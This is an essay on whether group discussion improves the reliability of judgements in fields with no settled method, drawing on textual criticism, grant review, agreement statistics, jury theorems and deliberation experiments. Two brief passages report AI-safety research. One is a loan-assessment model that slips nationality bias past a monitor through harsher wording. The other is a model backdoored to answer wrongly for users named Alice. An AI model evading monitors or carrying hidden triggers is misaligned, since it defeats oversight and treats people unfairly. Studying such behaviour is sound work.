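# Whether group discussion makes judgements more reliable when no method is settled

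## What reliability means when there is no agreed way to check an answer

Group deliberation is the exchange of reasons among people who have to judge the same matter, such as juries, ethics committees, grant panels, editorial boards and teams of researchers sorting interview transcripts into themes. The usual argument for it is that people notice more, and correct more of each other's mistakes, when they talk than when they work alone. In mathematics or chemistry, a sceptic can test that claim by checking the answers, because others can look for gaps in a proof or repeat an assay. Fields such as philosophy and the interpretation of texts have no agreed way to check answers, so participants may be unable to tell whether a discussion has moved them towards the truth or only towards agreement.

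These fields lack a settled method, which is a procedure that competent people in a field accept as deciding whether an answer is right. The procedure may be slow, expensive or occasionally mistaken, but it counts as settled because people who disagreed beforehand accept its result.

### Three questions without a settled method

In the Gospel of Mark (1:41), a leper asks Jesus to heal him. Nearly all manuscripts describe Jesus as moved with pity, but one Greek manuscript, Codex Bezae, and a few old Latin ones describe him as angry. Copyists had an obvious reason to change anger to pity and hardly any reason to do the reverse, which supports anger, while the spread of the manuscripts supports pity. Lorenz (2016), in *Counting Witnesses for the Angry Jesus in Mark 1:41*, reports that the committee behind a standard Greek edition chose pity because of the "diversity and character" of the evidence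 for it, while the commentator M. D. Hooker judged anger almost certainly correct. One major English translation prints "indignant" and another "moved with pity". A newer critical edition, ECM Mark, keeps the standard Greek wording here; its list of changes, *Textual changes as against NA28*, has no entry between 1:4 and 2:12. Everyone in the dispute accepts manuscripts as evidence, but nobody has a procedure for deciding how much weight to give a copyist's likely motive against them.

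Reviewers of a grant proposal have to estimate the worth of work that nobody has done yet. They can check whether the budget adds up and whether the sample is large enough. But they must also judge whether the project is important and original, and competent reviewers weigh those qualities differently. Rejected projects often never run, so there are no results to check the reviewers' judgement against.

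The third case is the transcript of an AI model. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a language model that other researchers trained to assess loan applications. The model summarises each application, and another copy of it reads the summary and decides. The training rewards the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalises any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. After training, the model describes applicants of disfavoured background in more critical language, which gets past the monitor. It may be deliberately concealing information, or it may equally have acquired a reflex to write harshly about some nationalities. The summary reads the same either way. Smith and colleagues lean towards the reflex because the training was so narrow, but they think only further experiments could tell,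 such as varying the prompt and tracking how the behaviour changes. Role-play adds another ambiguity, since a model that lies inside a fictional scenario may only be following the instruction to play a liar. To call a model strategically deceptive is to make a claim about its beliefs and goals, and Smith and colleagues allow that, in the worst case, the evidence for current models may not be enough to settle such claims.

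### Conceptual questions and conceptual research

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) calls questions of this sort "conceptual". Roughly, a question is conceptual if people can't realistically get the true answer to check against and have no widely accepted method for resolving it, but can still make progress by considering and debating arguments. Free will and most of ethics qualify. The Riemann hypothesis does not, because mathematicians know what a proof would have to do, even though nobody knows whether the hypothesis is true. Many subjects include both kinds of question. For example, which properties a voting rule ought to have is a conceptual question, but whether a given list of properties is self-contradictory is a mathematical one.

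Without the clause about progress, a discussion would have nothing to work on. Cooper and colleagues illustrate the clause with a critic who objects that utilitarianism runs into trouble when utilities are infinite. If the theory's defender had restricted the claim to finite cases, the objection is nearly irrelevant, and people can see that whatever they think of utilitarianism.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls research conceptual when evaluators cannot rely on empirical feedback or on formal methods such as proof. They think about the work, argue, and come to a view, but never get to see the answer. The definition depends on how the work can be evaluated, whatever skill went into it. Einstein's relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but it falls outside the definition because it could be tested with predictions and mathematics.

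Whether a question fits this definition also depends on when the judgement is made. A forecast for 2040 can eventually be checked, but too late for people who must decide now whether to rely on it. Other questions become easier to check over time. Carlsmith notes that some older theoretical discussions of deceptive AI have become partly testable as models have grown more capable.

### Reliability, validity and agreement

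Reliability is the degree to which a judgement would come out the same if equally qualified judges made it again. Validity is the degree to which the judgement is correct, or measures what its users want it to measure. Suppose a laboratory trains ten people to label every false statement by a model as deception. They will agree almost perfectly but be wrong each time the model was merely mistaken. High reliability therefore proves little about validity. Where a right answer exists, though, low reliability shows that some judgements are wrong, because two panels that reach opposite verdicts cannot both be correct.

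Deliberation differs from aggregation, which means taking a vote, mean or median of judgements that people made separately, without exchanging reasons. Most real panels talk and then vote, so a good verdict could result from the discussion or from combining the members' judgements. To find out which, an investigator has to collect the members' private scores before the meeting and compare their simple average with the panel's verdict.

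Agreement within a panel should also be distinguished from agreement between panels. Within-panel agreement is how close the members of one panel are to each other, and between-panel agreement is how close the verdicts of separate panels are on the same case. Only between-panel agreement is direct evidence of whether an applicant, or an AI developer, would have received the same verdict from other people.

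Statisticians have several measures of agreement. The simplest is the percentage of cases on which two judges give the same label, and it flatters judges who seldom use one of the labels. Say two reviewers each read 100 transcripts and each call 90 of them honest and 10 deceptive. They agree on 86. That sounds respectable, but two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa, one of the tests that Halpin (2024), in *Inter-Coder Agreement in Qualitative Coding*, discusses for researchers who classify text, corrects for this:

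κ = (O − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is (O − C) / (1 − C), where O is the observed share of agreements and C is the share that chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22.

For scores on a scale the usual measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases, as opposed to differences between the judges who scored the same case. In its simplest form:

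ICC = B / (B + W)

B is the variance between cases, such as proposals, and W is the variance among the scores that one case receives. The ICC approaches 1 when judges give each case similar scores but the scores differ widely between cases.

Both measures of reliability assume that the judges worked alone. If the scores were given after a discussion, the same formulas instead measure how far the discussion produced consensus.

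### Two panels and one proposal

In an invented example, two panels of three people score the same proposal from 1 to 10, first privately and then again after discussion.

| | Private scores | Mean | Scores after discussion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 |
| Panel B | 4, 6, 8 | 6 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 |

Each panel's scores spanned four points before discussion and were unanimous afterwards, but the gap between the panel means grew from 1 to 3. Panel A settled on its middle score, and panel B adopted its highest. With a funding line at 7, both averages would have been too low for funding before the meeting. Afterwards, funding would depend on which panel reviewed the proposal.

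Discussion can raise the intraclass correlation among the members of one panel while lowering it between the verdicts of two panels. Suppose that proposals differ from one another with a variance of 4.5, and that gaps of this size, in either direction, occur on every proposal. Among the members of one panel, W falls from 4 to 0, so the coefficient rises from about 0.53 to 1. Between the two panels' verdicts, W rises from 0.5 to 4.5, so the coefficient falls from 0.9 to 0.5. A funder who measured agreement only within panels would report that discussion had improved reliability.

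Even so, the example does not prove that the discussion did harm. If the project deserved an 8, panel B reached the right score and panel A's average did not change. The average error of the two verdicts then fell from 2.5 points to 1.5, while the disagreement between them tripled. Less repeatable verdicts can therefore be closer to the truth on average, though nobody could tell from the scores alone whether these were.

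### Agreement produced by talk: coding interviews

Social scientists face this problem when they code interviews, that is, when they label passages of a transcript by theme. *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) describes a project with 101 interviews at think tanks and government research units, and a scheme of 60 codes. The principal investigator and an undergraduate assistant coded sample transcripts separately, compared results, rewrote the definitions and tried again. Their agreement did not rise above 54 per cent for all codes together and 65 per cent for the nine broadest. They then coded another transcript and discussed each discrepancy, after which agreement rose to 96 and 97 per cent respectively.

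Campbell and colleagues reserve "reliability" for coders who work in isolation and call the outcome of negotiation "agreement". Their two coders, an investigator and an assistant, settled 91 per cent of their disputes, and the assistant deferred to the investigator in 69 per cent of those. Campbell and colleagues conclude from this that the investigator was the more accurate coder, correct 87 per cent of the time against the assistant's 75. But they treat the negotiated code as the correct one. Both percentages can be rebuilt from the broad codes by adding each coder's share of the settled disputes to the 65 per cent on which the two had agreed from the start, so the difference between them shows only who prevailed more often.

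The investigator knew the subject far better than the student, so the student may well have deferred to that knowledge. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the student may instead have been giving way to a professor, and that it is probably impossible to know for sure. As evidence against this, they cite a comfortable working relationship, the investigator's own concessions, and the 9 per cent of disputes in which neither would give way. They infer that equally knowledgeable coders would largely reproduce the investigator's work, but they had no such coders to test this.

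Halpin (2025), in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*, describes problems from his own projects. In a study of educational material for cancer patients, a medical illustrator often deferred to the senior researcher who was coding with them. In another study, on recruiting pregnant people into research, team members gave up a code in one passage to win support in another, and rarely recorded these trades. These are recollections, and they don't measure how often such things happen. They do show that a team can reach a high level of negotiated agreement without anyone learning anything about the text.

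### Substitutes for an answer key

Investigators who want to know more than whether a group agreed have four partial replacements for the missing key.

The most direct check is to have a second panel judge the same cases without contact with the first. This measures reproducibility, and it would have exposed the split in the invented example. It cannot establish that the judgements are true, because the two panels may share training, reading and blind spots. Lorenz makes a similar point about manuscripts. Four Latin copies support the reading in which Jesus is angry, but if they all descend from one translation, they count as a single witness to the Greek.

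An investigator can also test stability by giving the same people the same case again after a delay. Memory spoils the test if the delay is short, and people with a lasting prejudice can easily give the same answer twice. The grades they use must also keep the same meaning. The committee that edited the Greek New Testament graded its certainty about disputed readings from A to D. In the third edition, A meant that the text was "virtually certain" and D meant that there was a very high degree of doubt. *Textual Optimism* (Ward, 2008) reports the scholar Kent Clarke's finding that the grades later drifted upwards, and his complaint that the editors had meanwhile redefined the letters so that each expressed more confidence. A reader who compared only the letters would therefore underestimate the rise in confidence.

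When a test uses a planted answer, its designers know the correct answer but the judges do not. Carlsmith suggests inserting subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, finding people who miss them, and testing whether some procedure helps those people catch them. This is the only one of the four substitutes that gives immediate evidence of validity. However, the flaws a designer can be sure of may be unlike the flaws that divide experts. Sometimes even the designer is unsure of the correct answer. Smith and colleagues mention a model that researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. The researchers know the trigger, but it is still unclear whether the behaviour is strategic deception or a conditioned response.

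Finally, people can check some judgements against later outcomes, such as whether a forecast comes true or a funded project produces something. These outcomes can test validity on the questions people care about, but they come after the decision, projects that nobody funded have none, and people may still dispute what should count as success. Many philosophical questions will never have an outcome to check against.

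### What "improve" can mean

Some questions may have no single right answer. The earliest text of Mark 1:41 presumably had one word or the other, so one side is wrong even if nobody ever learns which. But if an AI model has no determinate beliefs or goals, two careful readers might label the transcript differently without either making a mistake. Halpin describes approaches to qualitative research that judge an analysis by its depth and transparency and do not treat agreement between coders as a measure of quality.

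The claim that discussion improves judgement is ambiguous. It may mean that the judgement becomes more repeatable, which a second panel can test in any field. It may mean that the judgement is more often true, which requires that there be a truth, and investigators need a planted answer or a later outcome to test against. Or it may mean that the judgement is better reasoned, because the panel members have met the serious objections and dropped the arguments that failed. Cooper and colleagues hope for improvement in this third sense, since people who disagree about a conclusion can often agree about an argument for it. They had a handful of experts rate arguments before and after discussion, partly to test this. Carlsmith finds a fair amount of consensus in philosophy about what counts as good work, but still thinks the remaining disagreement is reason for pessimism. The people who grade the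 reasoning also have no answer key, so a second panel needs to check their grades as much as the original verdicts.

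## What the mathematics of group judgement predicts

Mathematical models of group judgement assume that one answer is right, which people in these fields cannot check, and predict how often a group would find it. The models cannot show that a particular panel was correct, but they give a standard that discussion has to beat, because a group that votes without talking already gains some accuracy from its size.

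### The jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the first mathematical result on the reliability of majority judgement in 1785. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) lists its assumptions. A group chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct, and the two are equally likely to be correct beforehand. Each member has the same probability p of being right, and members choose independently. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its probability of being right approaches one as it grows. If p is below one half, that probability approaches zero.

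For an odd number N of members, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), summed from h = (N + 1)/2 to h = N

where C(N, h) is the number of ways of picking h members out of N. Take five judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Exactly three of them are right on 34.6 per cent of questions, exactly four on 25.9 per cent and all five on 7.8 per cent, so the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority is right on 31.7 per cent. With 101 judges the figures are about 98 and 2 per cent.

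Anyone who could recognise a group of the second kind could benefit by adopting the opposite of its verdicts. In a field with a settled method, such a group is easy to recognise because somebody can check a sample of its past answers. Without a settled method, the two groups look identical. In both, the five votes split 5–0 on 8.8 per cent of questions, 4–1 on 33.6 per cent and 3–2 on 57.6 per cent, and each judge sides with the majority about 70 per cent of the time.

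Statisticians have looked for ways round this. Grofman and colleagues describe a nineteenth-century model by Siméon Poisson that lets an investigator work out how accurate jurors are and how many defendants are guilty, using the rates of conviction and acquittal and an assumed rule for how juries reach verdicts. But jurors who are right 60 per cent of the time, in a court where 70 per cent of defendants are guilty, cast the same pattern of votes as jurors who are right 40 per cent of the time in a court where 30 per cent are guilty. So the investigator has to assume that jurors are right more than half the time. Another of the thirteen theorems requires the same assumption about exam candidates. It gives a method of marking a true-false exam without an answer key by counting how often each candidate agrees with the majority.

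### Shared causes of error

A secret ballot does not make votes independent in the sense the theorem needs. Judges who never meet may still have relied on the same misleading witness, learned the same concepts or sat in the same heat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), common causes like these usually lead correct votes to cluster, and therefore errors too.

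Suppose the evidence is sound on 80 per cent of questions, where each judge is right 70 per cent of the time, and misleading on the other 20 per cent, where each is right only 20 per cent of the time. Average accuracy is still 60 per cent. But a very large group would now be right on no more than 80 per cent of questions, because it would get nearly all those with sound evidence right and nearly all the others wrong. Adding voters would make those errors more certain.

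Theorists can keep the assumption of independence by considering each set of circumstances separately, since judges who share a misleading document may still err independently given that document. But theorists can then no longer assume that judges do better than chance in every set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a basic tension between the theorem's two main premises, and rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible.

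Discussion might help by making it rarer for group members to face circumstances in which they are more likely to be wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, illustrate this with an example in which 70 per cent of competence levels lie below one half before deliberation and 30 per cent afterwards. The majority verdict of a large group would then go from usually wrong to usually right. But the numbers are invented, and it would be just as easy to reverse them so that discussion made the group less reliable.

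### Averages, and what correlated judges are worth

Panels that score cases usually average the scores. If the judges' deviations are independent, averaging k scores leaves the between-case variance B unchanged and divides the within-case variance W by k, so the intraclass correlation becomes B / (B + W/k). In terms of R, the reliability of a single judge, this becomes the Spearman–Brown formula:

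reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

If one judge's scores have a reliability of 0.2, averaging the scores of three judges raises it to 0.43, and averaging ten raises it to 0.71, without any discussion. This gain is only in repeatability. If a quarter of the variance between proposals reflects their merit and the rest reflects unrelated differences in how well the applicants write, the average score becomes almost perfectly repeatable with enough judges, but its correlation with merit can never exceed 0.5.

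The Spearman–Brown calculation counts everything that judges have in common as information about the case. To see what shared error costs, let each judge's error have variance V and let any two judges' errors have correlation r. The average of k such errors has variance V(1 + (k − 1)r) / k. The average of n fully independent errors has variance V/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judgements:

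n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation r is 0.25, five judges are worth 2.5 independent ones, and twenty are worth about 3.5. As the number of judges k grows, the equivalent number of independent judges n approaches 1/r, so no panel with this correlation can be worth more than four. The same limit applies to panels of language models, for which researchers have measured such correlations. The formula is exact for averages but only a rough guide for majority votes.

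A correlation of 0.2 between judges' scores can come from real differences in merit or from a prejudice that the judges share. If merit is the cause, 0.2 is the reliability of a single judge's scores, and averaging ten judges raises the reliability to 0.71. But if the cause is a shared prejudice, even a panel of thousands is no more accurate than five independent judges. Finding out which is the cause requires knowing the correct answers, or at least having a second panel without the same prejudice.

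### What discussion has to gain

Discussion can raise p by correcting individual mistakes, but it also raises r by making the remaining mistakes more alike. If it leaves the five judges unanimous, the panel's verdict is right exactly as often as their shared opinion. Judges who each start at 60 per cent accuracy reach 68.3 per cent in a silent vote, so discussion does better only if the shared opinion is more accurate than that. With nine judges the threshold is 73.3 per cent, because a silent vote among nine is more accurate.

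Most discussions end without full agreement. In a simple model of this, the judges adopt one common view on a fraction r of questions and vote independently on the rest. If discussion raises each judge's accuracy from 60 to 65 per cent, the majority verdict becomes more accurate as long as r stays below about 0.72. If discussion doesn't raise individual accuracy, any convergence makes the verdict less accurate. A vote without discussion is easier to improve on when the judges shared errors from the start. In the same model, an initial correlation of 0.2 lowers that vote's accuracy to 66.6 per cent.

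Group judgement suffers particularly when members follow the same person. Grofman and colleagues consider voters who each follow an opinion leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise decide for themselves. Everyone, including the leader, is right 60 per cent of the time when judging alone. In a large group, about 68 per cent vote correctly when the leader is right, but only 48 per cent do when the leader is wrong. The majority therefore nearly always agrees with the leader, and the group is about as reliable as one person. In a group of five, including the leader, the loss is smaller, with the majority's chance of being right falling from 68.3 to 65.3 per cent.

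### Social decision schemes

These calculations do not specify how a group gets from its members' first opinions to a verdict. In 1973 the psychologist James Davis proposed describing this with a social decision scheme, a table with a row for each way the members may be divided at the start. Each row gives the probability that the group ends up with each possible answer. A twelve-person jury choosing between guilty and not guilty has thirteen rows, from 12–0 to 0–12. To predict verdicts, an investigator multiplies the probability of each starting division by the probabilities in its row and adds up the results for each verdict.

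A scheme summarises everything that happens in the discussion, including persuasion, pressure and fatigue, and it may differ from the official voting rule. Applied to five randomly assembled judges, some simple schemes give very different results:

| How the group settles | Groups right if 60% of individuals are right | Groups right if 40% of individuals are right |
|---|---|---|
| Each side wins in proportion to its initial support | 60% | 40% |
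| The initial majority wins | 68.3% | 31.7% |
| Any answer with a supporter is equally likely to win | 53.4% | 46.6% |
| One supporter of the right answer is enough | 99.0% | 92.2% |
| One supporter of the wrong answer is enough | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, used such schemes to ask whether groups are more biased than individuals. They found fewer than thirty studies that compared the two, covering fifteen kinds of bias. Discussion made some biases worse, reduced others and left others unchanged. Worsening was the most frequent outcome, but not by enough to count as a rule.

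Their analysis shows how a single process could produce such a mixture. Suppose that prejudicial publicity before a trial makes individual jurors ten percentage points more likely to convict. If the evidence is balanced, so that 45 per cent of jurors would convict without the publicity and 55 per cent with it, juries of eleven that follow their initial majority will widen the difference to about 27 points. If the evidence is weak and the individual rates are 5 and 15 per cent, hardly any jury starts with a majority for conviction, and the difference shrinks to about 0.3 of a point. Two laboratories could therefore study the same bias in the same kind of jury and report opposite effects of discussion if the evidence in their cases differed in strength.

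Kerr and colleagues apply this to an experiment by Kaplan and Miller, who showed mock jurors a trial in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors rated the defendant guiltier if his own lawyer had been obnoxious. After ten minutes of discussion in groups of twelve, this effect had disappeared. Kaplan thought that jurors had talked mostly about the evidence, which diluted their prejudices. But the evidence in each version was clearly strong or clearly weak, so a simple majority process would also have suppressed the bias, whatever the jurors discussed. The disappearance of a bias is therefore poor evidence that anyone reasoned better.

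The one-supporter schemes depend on demonstrability, the degree to which a member with the right answer can show the others that it is right. Kerr and colleagues stress that members judge this by a shared standard of proof, which may be mistaken. They cite an experiment by Tindale and colleagues in which the wrong answer was evidently more persuasive than the right one. It tested the conjunction error, which is judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. Four-person groups in which only one member had made the error beforehand still made it 58 per cent of the time.

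Where members have no accepted standard of proof, as in many ethical, political and aesthetic matters, the psychologist Patrick Laughlin expects the initial majority to win. Conceptual questions seem to belong in this category. A group that follows its initial majority amplifies whatever its members tended to think at the start, exactly as much as a silent majority vote would. Discussion would then win over the minority without changing any of the group's verdicts. Investigators can test this in any field, because they need only the members' private first votes and the group's final decisions. If minorities often prevail, investigators still need other evidence to tell whether the better arguments won.

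### Voting on the parts of a question

Many verdicts depend on several conditions, as when a panel funds a proposal only if it is both important and feasible. The panel can vote on the proposal as a whole, or vote on importance and feasibility separately and fund the proposal if both pass. *The Accuracy of Group Majorities for Disjunctive and Conjunctive Decision Tasks* (Grofman, 1985) compares the two procedures for three judges who decide by majority.

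Suppose each of three judges is independently right about each condition with probability s. If the proposal meets both conditions, a judge who considers it as a whole recognises this with probability s². A majority vote on the whole is then right with probability 3s⁴ − 2s⁶, and majority votes on the two parts are both right with probability (3s² − 2s³)². The probability is higher for voting on the parts by 6s⁴(1 − s)², which is positive for every s between 0 and 1. Separate votes help because a judge who is wrong about one condition can still vote correctly on the other, whereas in a vote on the whole that one mistake makes the judge vote no.

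For a proposal that deserves rejection the advantage reverses. Grofman's formulas cover the case in which both conditions fail, and the same reasoning extends to a proposal that meets only one. With s at 0.8:

| The proposal meets | Right verdict, vote on the whole | Right verdict, votes on the parts |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| One condition | 93.1% | 90.7% |
| Neither condition | 99.5% | 98.9% |

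Grofman therefore recommends voting on each condition separately when a claim needs all of them to hold, if the claim is probably true or if wrongly rejecting it would be the worse mistake. If the claim needs only one of several conditions, the same circumstances favour a single vote on the whole claim. For example, a panel checking whether a paper contains either of two fatal flaws would do better to vote once on whether the paper is flawed if it thinks a flaw likely.

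This advice assumes that the judges agree on what the parts are. Suppose a panel defines deception by an AI model as a false statement that the model represents as false and makes in order to mislead. The panel can vote on the three conditions separately, which at least makes a disagreement easier to locate. But a member who thinks deception requires no intention rejects the definition itself, and adding up votes on its parts cannot settle that. The calculation also assumes that a judge's errors on different conditions are unrelated, but a reviewer charmed by a proposal will probably overrate both its feasibility and its importance.

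### Models of the discussion itself

*Voting, deliberation and truth* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2016) bases a model of deliberation on the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury starts at eleven to one for conviction and ends in unanimous acquittal. Each member has a fixed probability of being right and a separate ability to tell how reliable the others are. After all the members vote, each uses Bayes' theorem to revise their own confidence in light of the others' votes, weighted by the estimated reliability of each voter. They then vote again. Arguments enter the model only indirectly, by making the members' estimates of one another's reliability more accurate from round to round.

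If the members are equally reliable, do better than chance and recognise this about each other, they converge on whatever the majority believed at the start. A jury of equals that began at eleven to one for conviction would convict. Five judges who are each right 60 per cent of the time would end up unanimous, and their verdict would be right 68.3 per cent of the time. Each judge would become more accurate, so those who feel they learned something from the discussion may well be right, but the group's verdict would be the same as if they had only voted.

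In mixed groups, deliberation can do better than a vote because it gives more weight to the better judges. The most accurate rule for independent judges weights each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. In an example from Grofman and colleagues, five judges have accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. An equal vote is right about 88 per cent of the time and a suitably weighted one about 93 per cent. A chairperson who knew the accuracies could apply the weights without discussion. In Hartmann and Rafiee Rad's model, discussion substitutes for that knowledge, but it can be a poor substitute. They simulated groups in which two thirds of the members were right 60 per cent of the time and the rest 75 per cent. With fifteen members, deliberation beat voting only if the members' initial ability to judge one another exceeded 0.6, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means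 perfect knowledge. With 33 members, the threshold fell to 0.4.

Without a settled method, it is hard for members to judge each other's reliability. They have few confirmed successes to go by, so they may rely on seniority, fluency or agreement with themselves. The student who deferred to the principal investigator in Campbell and colleagues' coding project was making an estimate of this kind, and nobody could check it. In the model, these estimates improve only because Hartmann and Rafiee Rad assume that they do. They also assume that votes are independent in every round, although second-round votes already incorporate the first round, so members count the same opinions repeatedly. They admit that this assumption is doubtful as a description of real deliberation, but defend it as a standard for rational deliberators.

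Dietrich and Spiekermann (2024), in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, model the exchange of reasons more directly. Each member starts with some items of evidence, which may be facts, arguments or intuitions, and votes for the answer they favour on balance. In discussion, members may fail to share an item or to absorb one that someone else shares. Dietrich and Spiekermann identify three defects of voting that discussion could repair: evidence that many members hold is counted too many times, well-informed members have no more say than ignorant ones, and sometimes no member holds both halves of an argument that works only as a whole. In their analysis, deliberation reliably reduces the second and third defects but can make the first worse. This happens when members start with separate evidence, when they share badly but absorb well, or when some items are much easier to share or absorb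 than others.

Sharing a little evidence can make a group's judgement less reliable than sharing none. In one example, five judges each hold one private item of evidence and are each right 60 per cent of the time. If they vote without discussion, each item counts once and the majority is right 68.3 per cent of the time. If one vivid item reaches everybody while the other four stay private, then under the model's assumptions average individual accuracy rises to about 63 per cent, but the majority's accuracy falls to about 65 per cent because the shared item influences all five votes. If every item reaches everybody, the judges become unanimous and are right 71.4 per cent of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend discussion in which members share a great deal and no kind of evidence has an advantage, even if some people speak more than others.

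In this model, members pass on evidence without calculating how it will affect the vote. Game theorists drop that assumption, and some have found that people who all want the correct outcome can still have reasons to withhold or distort what they know. Dietrich and Spiekermann say their closest precursor is a 2021 model by Ding and Pivato, who treat deliberation as the disclosure of information. In *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy*, Perote-Peña and Piggins (2013) combine debate with a voting rule for three alternatives and identify conditions under which a group always reaches the correct choice. Such results are useful only to the extent that people can tell whether a real committee meets the conditions.

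Dietrich and Spiekermann's basic model also assumes that each item of evidence, on average, favours the truth and that the errors in different items are independent. These assumptions are reasonable for repeated measurements. On a conceptual question, many of the items are arguments, often from the same few books, and the people exchanging them cannot establish beforehand whether they tend to favour the truth. If each item favoured the wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, sharing everything would make the five judges unanimous but lower their accuracy from 31.7 per cent to 28.6 per cent.

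## Experiments on groups with and without a provable answer

Experimenters can test discussion most easily on questions whose answers they already know, and most of the evidence that it helps comes from such questions. Patrick Laughlin called a task intellective if it has an answer that somebody can demonstrate to be correct, as an algebra problem does. A group succeeds at such a task by finding that answer. Judgemental tasks, such as reaching a jury verdict or choosing the design of a monument, have no demonstrably correct answer, and a group succeeds at them by reaching agreement. Interpreting a text and rating a grant proposal are mostly judgemental.

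### What makes an answer demonstrable

In 1986 Laughlin and a co-author, Ellis, listed the conditions under which one member can demonstrate an answer to the others. As summarised by Levine and Smith, in *Group Cognition*, there are four:

1. The members agree on a verbal or mathematical system for obtaining the answer.
2. They have enough information to derive it within that system.
3. At least one member knows the answer and has the ability and the motivation to demonstrate it.
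4. The others can recognise a correct answer when someone presents it.

Where no method is settled, the first condition fails by definition, and the other three become hard to meet or assess. For example, scholars dispute whether Mark described Jesus as angry or as moved with pity. The surviving manuscripts may contain enough information to decide, but scholars have no agreed way to tell. One scholar may well hold the right reading for good reasons and still be unable to demonstrate it. Her colleagues can recognise that she is senior, fluent or on their side, but not that her reading is correct.

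One step of an argument can meet the conditions even when its conclusion does not. Nobody can demonstrate to a grant panel that a project is important, but a reviewer who notices that the budget leaves out the cost of the main instrument can quickly show the others. Levine and Smith also treat demonstrability as a matter of degree that depends on the people as well as the task. For example, a statistician can demonstrate to other statisticians a flaw that historians would have to take on trust.

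### One member with the right answer

If a solution is obvious once someone states it, a group usually succeeds as long as one member has it, a pattern psychologists call "truth wins". For example, a member who has solved an algebra problem can usually persuade the others even if she starts out alone, because they can check each step. Questions about vocabulary, analogies and general knowledge also have correct answers, but a lone member who remembers one can offer little beyond her word, so groups typically need two members who have it ("truth-supported wins"). If people are each right 40 per cent of the time, 92 per cent of randomly assembled groups of five will have at least one member with the answer, but only 66 per cent will have at least two.

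Stasson (1989), in *The influence of group discussion on future member performance*, gave groups of five an arithmetic problem and a choice between two gambles. The truth-wins rule described the arithmetic results well, and the majority-wins rule described the choices between gambles. Members of groups that solved the arithmetic problem did better afterwards than people who had worked alone, both on the same problem and on one with the same structure but different numbers. They did no better on a problem with a different structure. The pattern was the same a week later, so they had apparently learned a method for problems with the original structure.

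On the gambles, people whose group had opposed them were more likely to change their strategy than people whose group had backed them or who had worked alone. That effect also lasted a week, even though the gambles had no correct answer to learn, so a lasting change of mind is weak evidence that someone has learned anything.

Even on factual questions, discussion doesn't always lead groups to the right answer. Collins's *Group deliberation* gives figures from a 1938 experiment in which Thorndike had people answer questions alone and then in groups. Groups that began with a correct majority gave the right answer 79 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for groups that began with a wrong majority. Overall, discussion produced the right answer in 66 per cent of cases, while majority voting would have done so in 62 per cent. In every 100 cases, discussion corrected about 17 wrong majorities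 and overturned about 13 right ones. It was about twice as likely to change a wrong majority as a right one, but the losses offset about three quarters of the gains.

### Rejecting errors and recognising truths

For some problems, people can prove an answer wrong but not right. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) used a card game of this kind to compare groups of four with sets of four people working alone. The experimenter has a rule in mind, such as "eights only", and lays down a card that fits it. Players then choose other cards, one at a time, and the experimenter shows whether each one fits. In the version Collins describes, players have ten trials to work out the rule.

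Laughlin and colleagues ranked the four individuals who worked alone and compared the groups with each rank. Groups found correct rules about as often as the second-best individuals. They matched the best individuals at avoiding rules the evidence had already contradicted.

The logic of the game helps explain the difference. If the four of diamonds fits, the rule could be "diamonds" or "fours". Playing the four of spades will eliminate one of these, and everyone can see which. But many other rules fit the same cards, and players cannot tell from the cards which to try next. Levine and Smith report that groups often decided by counting how many members supported each rule. The same players therefore followed the evidence when they rejected rules but tended to follow the majority when they chose among those that remained.

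In a second experiment, Laughlin and colleagues gave players more time and had them work with five arrays of evidence. The extra time helped, and groups equalled the best individuals on both measures. Discussion was much more useful for criticising ideas than for generating them. In the first experiment, groups with more evidence to consider disagreed more, and they responded by voting less, taking turns more and producing more rules that had emerged from the group itself, very few of which were correct.

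The Wason selection task is a common example of a problem that groups solve better than individuals. Suppose four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. A participant must turn over only the cards needed to test whether every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side. The correct choice is A and 7, but many people pick A and 4. A group member who sees the mistake can explain in a sentence that a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while no letter behind the 4 could.

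*Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* reports studies that replaced face-to-face groups with competitive auctions, in which participants' incentives could conflict. Participants learned as much on the Wason task from the auctions as from group discussion. This suggests that success on the task depends less on cooperation than on how easily people can check the answer once something has drawn their attention to it. If so, we can infer little from the groups' success on the Wason task about conversations in which nobody can check the answer.

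### Answers that nobody in the room can prove

Questions of fact can also resemble conceptual questions if group members have only a little evidence and cannot look anything up. They have to argue without proof, but the experimenter can still score their answers.

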